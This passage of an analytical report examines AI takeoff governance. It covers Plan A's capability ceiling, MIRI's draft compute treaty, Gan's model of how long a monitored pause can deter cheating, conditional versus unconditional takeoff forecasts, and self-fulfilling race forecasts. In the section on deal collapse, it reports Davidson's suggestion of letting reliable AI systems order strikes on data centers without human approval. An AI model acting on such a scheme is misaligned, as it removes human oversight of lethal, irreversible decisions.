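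The group calculates that a government secretly using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off runaway AI research. Gan's arrival formula similarly implies that a developer with 1.5% of a leading developer's chips, and no way to add more, would need over 21 years to complete takeoff, though better algorithms could shorten that.

Under Plan A, companies briefly stop training and then resume under a ceiling on capability, which the two governments raise together. The stock of chips keeps growing, about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040, according to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The deal mainly slows algorithmic progress. Companies must publish their research, and a joint body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. The AI Futures Project expects companies to invest less in discoveries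 they must give away, and wants most progress to come from larger computers.

Publication alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress enough. According to a reply to the group's announcement, one of the scenario's authors has agreed that most of the slowdown must come from regulators. Another reader doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. By the time a small American agency has understood the paper and reached the president, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no government thinks it worth a diplomatic crisis. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no real procedures for making decisions.

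Alexander gives several reasons for preferring slow progress to a full stop. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, as the START treaties between the United States and Russia did after a few decades, and a pause that ended before anyone had made AI safer would leave the world where it started. Hidden projects also get closer to success every year. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training runs may eventually need too little hardware for inspectors to find. Under Plan A, researchers would spend the pause using closely guarded expert-level AI to work on alignment, which they could not do if development had stopped in 2029.

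The strength of this argument depends on how soon a deal would collapse and how much AI at that level would help. The AI Futures Project considers a full stop, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative that might be better.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty in 2025 that would stop AI at a much lower level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The 10²⁴ limit is about a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1.

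Countries would also have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to be exempt could hardly be used to break the main limit.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as software improves. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a legal training run could match R1 after about 15 months, and after three years it could achieve as much as a run with 27 times the compute could at the start. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Under Plan A, companies would instead publish such research, and governments would decide which results to use.

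Readers of Plan A argued over the same choice. One wanted criminal penalties for spreading new results, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's labs. Another asked what would happen if researchers then found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, since both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting researchers' speech would have benefits, but would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

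MIRI's draft treaty would delay takeoff rather than slow it, because until development can proceed safely, the treaty would keep AI below the level at which takeoff begins. The speed of takeoff afterwards would depend on the chips and algorithms available when the treaty ended.

### How long a pause can hold

A pause lasts only while each country has time to respond if the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan illustrates how that time shrinks with two hypothetical countries that pause at the Automated Coder milestone while their compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower, which is six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly restarts on the first day. If it restarts two years later, it is no more capable than before, but it has 16 times as much compute, so it needs only 5.7 months.

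Whether cheating pays depends on four values that Gan assigns to each country. A country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one advances and the other doesn't respond, the one that advances gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts, and the cheat gets only the racing value of 1. Cheating therefore stops paying when the chance *p* that inspectors catch it is high enough that

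2.5 ≥ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

which requires *p* to be at least 32%.

Inspectors must discover cheating within the catch-up time of *w* months. If they discover it at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383 for that chance to reach 32%. If the catch-up time is halved, *m* must double to keep the same chance.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and pausing together gives each country 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will give up more than 1.5, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need at least 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

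| Month of the pause | Catch-up time for a secret program | Monitoring rate needed (at most 0.056 affordable) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

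| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | Month 31.8 |
| One month needed to restart after a finding | Month 14.8 |
| Two months needed to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

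Gan estimates that matched safety research, where the follower does as much as the leader, lowers the danger of a cooperative pause by about a third. This makes cooperation more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more monitoring. A catch-up time of 5.4 months is enough.

The date of 31.8 months instead depends on when Gan's pause is due to end, which is after 36 months. By month 31.8, a secret program could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. His equations imply that in a longer pause, monitoring at half the cost would support cooperation until about month 37.

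### What the dates rest on

The payoffs come from assumed values for survival and for strategic control, and Gan says there is no evidence on which to base either value. He also assumes the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race.

His takeoff simulations give much more extreme risks, 2.3% for a full 36-month pause and 80% for a race from the start. With those numbers, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to race credible, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement then holds only until month 10.4.

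Gan also treats catching up with a paused leader as a strategic victory. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and faces no response overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first, at month 39.6. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. Even where monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would pay for.

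The dates are therefore much less useful than the mechanism behind them. If compute grows while capability stands still, the later a secret program starts, the less time it will need to catch up, however much the governments value winning.

### Applying this to a five-year pause

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, well beyond all three of Gan's main dates. But by then, Plan A's compute doubles every one to three years instead of every six months. The results below come from applying those growth rates to Gan's equations and keeping his other inputs. The results for equal rivals assume that a secret program wins once it has made as much progress as a full-speed developer makes in the first 12 months of takeoff.

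| Compute doubles every | Follower six months behind | Equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 18.9 | Month 12.4 |
| 12 months | About month 42 | Month 22 |
| 18 months | The whole five years | Month 31 |
| 36 months | The whole five years | Month 60 |

Slower growth in compute helps a great deal, and it could be enough if one country is clearly behind. But Plan A also makes the United States and China more alike, because all companies' research becomes public and by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. The results for equal rivals are therefore more relevant, and in most of them cooperation ends long before the pause does.

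Pausing at a higher level of capability makes the problem worse. Gan's countries pause at the Automated Coder, but Plan A pauses at about the end of his takeoff period, when AI does research ten times as productively. On the scenario's default path, superintelligence follows top-expert-dominating AI by only two months. If a secret program needed two months to win, Gan's example would support cooperation on the first day only if monitoring cost less than 30% of what he assumes. Plan A's extra chips would also shorten those two months. The plan therefore needs inspectors who can detect cheating within days, and a response that works faster than restarting a rival program.

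### When a deal breaks down

If Plan A collapsed into a race, the chips built during the deal would make the rest of takeoff much faster than if the countries had never agreed. Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder". Total compute would be about 100 times as large by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and about a day in 2040. The effect is smaller under Gan's square-root assumption, but starting with 100 times as much compute would still shorten takeoff from 18 months to 2.9 months. A country that broke the deal could also immediately use all the published methods the joint body had banned.

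Plan A tries to prevent this with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded permission from the other country to keep running. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centers and stop giving its chips permission to run.

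Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to respond. As in nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation would discourage a country from destroying a cheat's data centers, since it would lose its own in return. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because most of the older chips that it and the United States keep in storage belong to the United States. Destroying all the chips not in storage would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth.

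This is the same credibility problem as in Gan's game, but the threat here would be much more damaging to carry out. As one possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval.

How much the extra speed matters depends on how dangerous takeoff would have been without a deal. For someone who thinks an uncontrolled takeoff would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway research, and the danger was only about 10%, a failed Plan A could create a fast takeoff that would not otherwise have happened. Davidson remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

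### Building fewer chips

One reply to the AI Futures Project proposes "Plan A*", which would tightly limit the supply of compute instead of limiting algorithms. Algorithmic research would continue, but more slowly. The reply's author thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Another reader wants the two countries to destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialized lithography machines those factories need. He estimates that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading AI systems again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the deal. He trusts governments to control machines much more than to control ideas.

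The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. It worries about hidden projects, because 100,000 secret chips would give a country little advantage when the world is full of data centers but might be decisive when there are almost none. The reader answered that spies would probably find such a project, and that chips wear out after about five years and there would be no factories left to replace them. One of the scenario's authors added that a deal is much less useful if nobody works with more capable AI while it lasts.

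Forethought leans toward a less drastic version, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. One argument against this is that larger computers may be a safer way to make AI more capable than better software, because large models can reason in readable text, whereas more efficient ones may reason in a form that people cannot follow. Software advances also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. But a government that limits chips first can build more later if it changes its mind, while one that builds them first would have to destroy valuable property to reverse course. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *additional research for plan a*, accepts that a version based on limiting compute could be easier to enforce.

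Gan's model gives another reason to limit chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing during a pause, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, and the same amount of monitoring would work in the fifth year as in the first. Better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time, so the countries would have to restrain algorithmic progress too.

### American and Chinese talks

Diplomacy so far has been much more limited than any of these plans. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

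Donald Trump and Xi went somewhat further in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune.

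Neither measure limits chips, training runs or research, so neither directly affects the speed of takeoff. The same week, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

The incident channel could help if the countries later agreed to a pause. A government that finds signs of secret training has to decide whether they point to cheating or an accident. In Gan's example, each month of delay before the government restarts ends cooperation about four months sooner.

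## Conditional and unconditional forecasts of takeoff

Nobody knows whether governments and companies will slow AI down, and anyone who forecasts takeoff has to deal with that uncertainty. A conditional forecast states what will happen if people follow a certain policy or behave in a certain way. An unconditional forecast averages over everything people might do, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each possibility is.

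Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that takeoff will last less than two years if developers go at full speed, and a 10% chance if they pace it. She also thinks there is a 30% chance of pacing. Her unconditional forecast is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

| Figure | Question it answers | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | How likely is a takeoff of under two years if nobody slows down? | A government that wants to know what pacing would have to prevent |
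| 10% | How likely is it under pacing? | A government that wants to know how much danger pacing would leave |
| 45% | How likely is it, given what people will probably do? | Someone with no influence over pacing, such as a university planning its research |

A government could learn very little from the 45% alone about whether to act. A forecaster who thought pacing made no difference could reach the same figure by giving 45% in both cases, and one who expected pacing to backfire could reach it by giving 40% at full speed and about 57% under pacing. The unconditional figure can also change without any new information about the technology. If an election doubled the chance of pacing to 60%, the original forecaster's figure would fall from 45% to 30%.

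Averaging takeoff lengths can mislead even more. If takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and six years under pacing, the probability-weighted average could be just under three years, although the forecaster doesn't expect a three-year takeoff in either case.

### Seeing a slowdown and causing one

"If developers slow down" can mean "if we learn that they have slowed down" or "if we make them slow down". The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of the modern theory of cause and effect on this distinction between observing and intervening. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm.

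Frightening evidence about AI may be like the air pressure. It makes governments and companies more willing to slow down, and it may also be a sign of fast progress. For example, anyone who heard why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 also learned something about what AI agents could do.

To see how much this can matter, imagine 1,000 possible futures. In 500 of them, the technology favors fast progress, and frightening incidents lead to a slowdown in 250. In the other 500, progress is harder, and a slowdown happens in only 50.

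| Technology | Slowdown? | Number of futures | Takeoff under two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors fast progress | Yes | 250 | 150 (60%) |
| Favors fast progress | No | 250 | 225 (90%) |
| Makes progress hard | Yes | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Makes progress hard | No | 450 | 90 (20%) |

A slowdown makes a short takeoff less likely with either kind of technology. But takeoff is short in 52% of the futures with a slowdown (155 of 300) and only 45% of those without one (315 of 700). An observer who compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that a slowdown makes a short takeoff more likely. If a government imposed a slowdown in all 1,000 futures, takeoff would be short in 35% of them, compared with 55% if nobody slowed down in any of them.

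The 52% and 45% are the right figures for an unconditional forecast, which comes to 47%, while the 35% and 55% are right for deciding whether to slow down. The forecaster in the opening example can use her 60% and 10% for both purposes only if the chance of pacing does not depend on how fast the technology would otherwise move.

The bias could also go the other way and make slowdowns look more effective than they are. A pacing law might take years to pass, so governments might manage to adopt one only if progress was already slow. A survey could reduce both biases by asking what would happen if a government adopted a specific rule for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI, such as a change of leadership.

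The distinction between conditional and unconditional forecasts matters for reading the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked them how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 2% chance of this happening by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

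The scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not why progress was slow, so it doesn't follow that a law slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths. Many respondents may have pictured a technology that had reached its limits. If a law had slowed progress instead, there could be large stocks of unused chips, and progress might speed up if the law lapsed.

Simulations such as the AI Futures Model avoid part of this problem, because a modeler can change the policy and keep the assumptions about the technology the same. The results still depend on whether those assumptions are correct.

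### What published forecasts assume

Among three of the best-known sources of AI forecasts, only the AI Futures Project states a condition about policy. The other two are the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people submit predictions.

| Forecast | Figure | Stated condition about policy | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Medians of 9 to 18 months from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Takeoff |
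| AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead's judgment | 60% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 | The same | Date |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 80% chance of AGI before 2100; if so, median 2050 | None | Date |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 80% chance of AGI before 2100; if so, median 2047 | None | Date |
| Metaculus, first "weakly general" AI | Medians of 2027 to 2028 during summer 2026 | None | Date |
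| Metaculus, first general AI | Medians of 2030 to 2032 during 2026 | None | Date |

The AI Futures Project considers a forecast that assumes full-speed development more informative than a guess at how much people will slow down. But it made this assumption explicit only in August 2026. Nobody knows how much slowdown its older figures included, so they are hard to compare with newer ones.

Even a full-speed forecast depends on guesses about what people will do. The model's projections of investment dated from December 2025, and Halstead, one of the forecasters, had since come to expect more spending. One of the group's three methods for dating the Automated Coder relies on AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers. The forecasters expect annual growth in that revenue to slow from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold. So "as fast as is technically feasible" means in practice that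 nobody deliberately holds AI back, though companies could still spend more or less than the forecasters expect.

The forecasters also adjust the model's takeoff lengths by hand, for technical reasons. The model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design and production, so Halstead gives each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three-quarters. He also assumes a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks will prevent any takeoff shorter than six months. A pacing rule could easily produce takeoffs as long as the ones his maximums remove.

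The AGI dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The experts' median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, not on any policy. Multiplying the 50% chance implied by that median by the 80% chance that AGI arrives at all gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A ban on selling such a system would therefore delay the date even if a company was already using one internally to speed up its research.

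The panel probably had some government action in mind. In a survey a few weeks later, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system for safety reasons by 2030. Such a restriction would not necessarily slow research, however.

The panel's dates may also be too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute designed the survey to examine the feedback loop in AI research, but the main results cover benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centers, and don't include a forecast of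 how long takeoff will last.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks for the date when someone devises, tests and publicly announces such a system. The tests include a two-hour conversation in which the AI has to pass for a human, according to Manifold's copy of the question. The question sets no condition on policy. Longterm Wiki reproduces forecasters' lists of factors that could change the date, including strong US regulation and a Chinese war with Taiwan. This suggests that at least some forecasters average over political events. Because the system must be publicly announced, secrecy could also delay the date without slowing AI.

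The gap between the two Metaculus dates, about three years in one set of July figures, is an unreliable estimate of the length of takeoff. One reason is that "weakly general" AI is a much lower bar than AI that matches human researchers. Another is that the gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the milestones. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which the two milestones arrive in 2027 and 2033, 2028 and 2029, or 2030 and 2031. The median dates are 2028 and 2031, three years apart, but the median gap is one year.

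Of these sources, only the AI Futures Project forecasts takeoff itself, and its forecast assumes that AI development proceeds at full speed. None of them gives a figure equivalent to the 45%.

### When readers miss the condition

One error is to treat a full-speed forecast as a prediction of what will happen. Suppose a foundation is considering safety research that will be useful only if takeoff lasts at least two years. If it relies on the full-speed figure in the opening example, it will give the research a 40% chance of being useful. The forecaster's overall probability is 55%, because pacing might make takeoff last longer. The foundation could therefore turn down a worthwhile project after misreading an accurate forecast.

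The same confusion makes full-speed forecasts hard to check. If a treaty stretches takeoff to five years, that doesn't refute a full-speed forecast of 18 months. But forecasters could also use a minor slowdown to excuse a bad forecast, so they would need to state in advance what counts as holding back, for example whether OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 does. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as its earlier scenario *AI 2027* predicted, and Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder one month earlier partly because of that comparison. Such comparisons are reasonable while deliberate slowdowns are small. If companies began to slow down substantially, observed progress would no longer show how fast AI could advance at full speed.

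The opposite error is to use a forecast that already assumes a policy response as a reason not to respond. Suppose the forecaster becomes 90% confident that governments will impose pacing, and her unconditional probability of a takeoff lasting less than two years falls to 15%. If an official finds this reassuring and cancels the pacing rule, the probability rises to 60%.

Readers could make this mistake with many published forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on catastrophes, some respondents gave lower probabilities because they expected early warning events to lead to protective rules. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that economists expected the economy to stay fairly close to past trends, although on average they gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They named policy responses among their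 reasons. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander considers how long AI might take to spread through the economy, and nearly all of his probability for a delay of more than ten years comes from regulation. A legislator would therefore be wrong to cite that long delay as proof that regulation is unnecessary, because the delay would be much less likely without regulation.

Companies and governments can also make this error about each other. Some of the institute's respondents doubted that governments would restrict AI releases soon, because they expected companies' voluntary restraint to take the place of state action. If companies expect governments to set the limits, both may do nothing because each is counting on the other.

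### Forecasting one's own decisions

An unconditional forecast is least useful to the people whose decisions it depends on. A president who is deciding whether to impose pacing gains nothing from learning that there is a 30% chance he will. If he treats the resulting 45% as a fixed fact, he overlooks that it partly reflects his own indecision. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are still choosing between. Others disagree, because people can often predict their own behavior quite well, as when someone expects to break a diet. But even if the president could predict his choice well, he would still have to work out what he should do.

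The remedy is to give a separate forecast for each policy he could choose. Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around questions of this kind, such as how AI's trajectory would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. Each forecast should still average over decisions that the president doesn't control, including those of his successors. Suppose he can adopt a pacing rule but there is a 40% chance that a later government will abandon it early enough to restore the full-speed odds. The chance of a takeoff under two years is then

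0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%,

not the 10% that applies if the rule lasts. If chips pile up while the rule is in force, the figure could be higher still.

Which forecasts are useful also depends on who is deciding. A company considering a slowdown needs to know what happens if it slows down and its rivals respond however they choose. In Gan's example, one company's near-total restraint lengthens its rivals' takeoff to about 20 months, while a common rule would lengthen takeoff to 69 months. A forecast conditional on "pacing" in general would badly mislead that company.

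Karger and colleagues come close to this approach in a survey about the economy. They asked the same people for unconditional forecasts, for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the effects of six specific policies. Separating these questions showed that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. A similar survey about takeoff could show whether forecasters disagree about the technology or about politics. The AI Futures Project has taken a step in this direction by adding the leading company's training run to its model, partly to estimate the effect of rules that reduce compute for AI development.

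The main drawback of conditional forecasts is that only one policy ever gets tried. If governments impose pacing, nobody will find out whether the full-speed forecast was right, so forecasters have no direct way to prove they are good at predicting what would have happened under other policies.

### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists face a similar problem, because future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people choose to emit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, bases its projections on several emissions scenarios. In its 2021 report, the best estimates of warming by the end of the century ran from 1.4°C in the lowest scenario to 4.4°C in the highest. The IPCC gave an uncertainty range for the climate's response in each scenario but did not estimate how likely each scenario was.

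A conditional forecast lets a government compare the consequences of different choices without accepting anyone's prediction of what it will choose. Sarma and colleagues justify a similar use of AI forecasts by pointing to defense planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely.

Critics reply that readers will assign probabilities anyway, and do it badly. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this objection to the IPCC's scenarios in 2001. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that many people presented a very high-emissions scenario as "business as usual" long after it had become unlikely. Readers could also treat a full-speed takeoff as business as usual, especially if it is the only case with a published number.

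The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, modelled its AI scenarios partly on the IPCC's. It began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement, and reduced the 512 possible combinations of answers to about ten. The Centre considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to concentrate on the decisions that lead to each outcome.

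This choice may lead a reader who sees a plateau and a rapid takeoff side by side to assume that they are equally likely. The scenarios also can't isolate the effect of a policy, because in those built around diplomacy, a major AI incident triggers the slowdown. This is the problem of frightening evidence again, and it makes the climate comparison less exact. Emissions policy has usually changed slowly as evidence about warming accumulated, whereas a single AI incident could reveal how fast the technology is moving and change policy within weeks.

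Schneider's objection is persuasive for choices the reader can't control. For example, an American official deciding on a pacing rule needs to know how likely China is to follow. Forecasters could meet both concerns by publishing the length of takeoff under each policy and, separately, the probability of each government's choices. The official could then ignore the probability for the United States and use the one for China.

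## Forecasts that can help bring about a fast takeoff

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it describes. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 that fails because so many depositors believe a rumor of its insolvency and withdraw their money at once that it cannot pay them all. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasted it with a "suicidal prophecy", which leads people to prevent what it predicts.

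Forecasters now use both terms more broadly, calling a forecast self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make the predicted outcome more likely, and self-defeating if they make it less likely. A forecast of fast takeoff could therefore be well founded and still be partly self-fulfilling. It would also be hard to check afterwards because, as Merton pointed out, a false prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right all along. If takeoff were fast after years of racing, the people who had predicted it would look right even if takeoff would have been slow without the racing.

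### When a public forecast can still be accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. The forecaster has to find a fixed point, a forecast that equals the outcome it produces. At least one exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

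Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 80% if developers race and 20% if they pace. A forecaster publishes a probability *f* of fast takeoff, and the more alarming the figure, the more likely developers are to race. If the chance that they race is exactly *f*, the true probability of a fast takeoff is

0.8 × *f* + 0.2 × (1 − *f*) = 0.2 + 0.6*f*.

Publishing a forecast of 90% makes the true probability 74%, and publishing 10% makes it 26%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, the solution of *f* = 0.2 + 0.6*f*. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls this kind of reaction "drift": the forecast pulls the true probability part of the way toward itself. If the forecaster keeps changing her forecast to match the resulting probability, she goes from 90% to 74%, 64% and 59%, approaching 50%.

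Now suppose developers react more sharply. They all pace if the published figure is 40% or less and all race if it is 60% or more. Between those points, the chance that they race rises steadily from 0% to 100%.

| Published probability | True probability, gradual reaction | True probability, sharp reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 45% | 47% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
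| 55% | 53% | 65% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% | 80% |

With the sharp reaction, forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% are all accurate once published, but 50% is unstable. If a forecaster publishes 55%, the true probability becomes 65%. When she corrects her forecast to match, everyone races and the probability rises to 80%. A forecaster who starts at 45% ends up at 20% in the same way. Both end with accurate forecasts about the same technology, but a fast takeoff is four times as likely in the first case. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the slower outcome.

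Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. If a government imposes pacing whenever the published probability of a fast takeoff is 50% or more, and developers race otherwise, the true probability is 80% after any forecast below 50% and 20% after any other. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, but here it jumps at 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that an accurate public prediction may also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

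Even when an accurate forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) argues that she would have to know exactly how people would react to the forecast, including how far they would believe it. The paper also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Expectations become self-fulfilling when nearly everyone is a tracker, as in a bank run. Drivers who avoid the road they expect others to take are hermits, and their expectations tend to be self-defeating. AI companies that race because they expect their rivals to race are trackers.

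Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make things worse. A common scoring method penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between her probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with the gradual reaction, publishing the accurate 50% gives her a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. Publishing 100% makes developers race, so she has an 80% chance of no penalty and a 20% chance of a penalty of 1, which averages 0.2. She scores better by exaggerating and pushing the world toward her forecast. The accurate forecast has the worst expected score, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can also happen in a more general setting.

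*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the forecaster's influence is limited, better scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast on a yes-or-no question as close to a fixed point as desired. It also proves that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as how many years takeoff will last.

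### The charge against race rhetoric

In AI, the worry is that a forecast of fast takeoff implies that whoever is ahead will gain a decisive lead. This gives governments and companies a reason to race, and racing makes takeoff faster. Most critics who warn of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI are concerned with talk of a race in general, and takeoff forecasts are only part of that talk.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that the risk of conflict could rise. But they accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI.

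By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had written *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. Another paper he co-wrote, which Transformer drew on for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, argued against AI safety regulation by calling Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

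In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri examines how officials and companies use the race as an argument against rules. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation and going faster makes the country safer, and Abiri disputes all three. His examples include OpenAI's warning to the US government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law.

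*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use both an arms race and speculative existential risks as pretexts for discarding safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection warn that describing AI development as a race could become self-fulfilling, whether or not the description is accurate.

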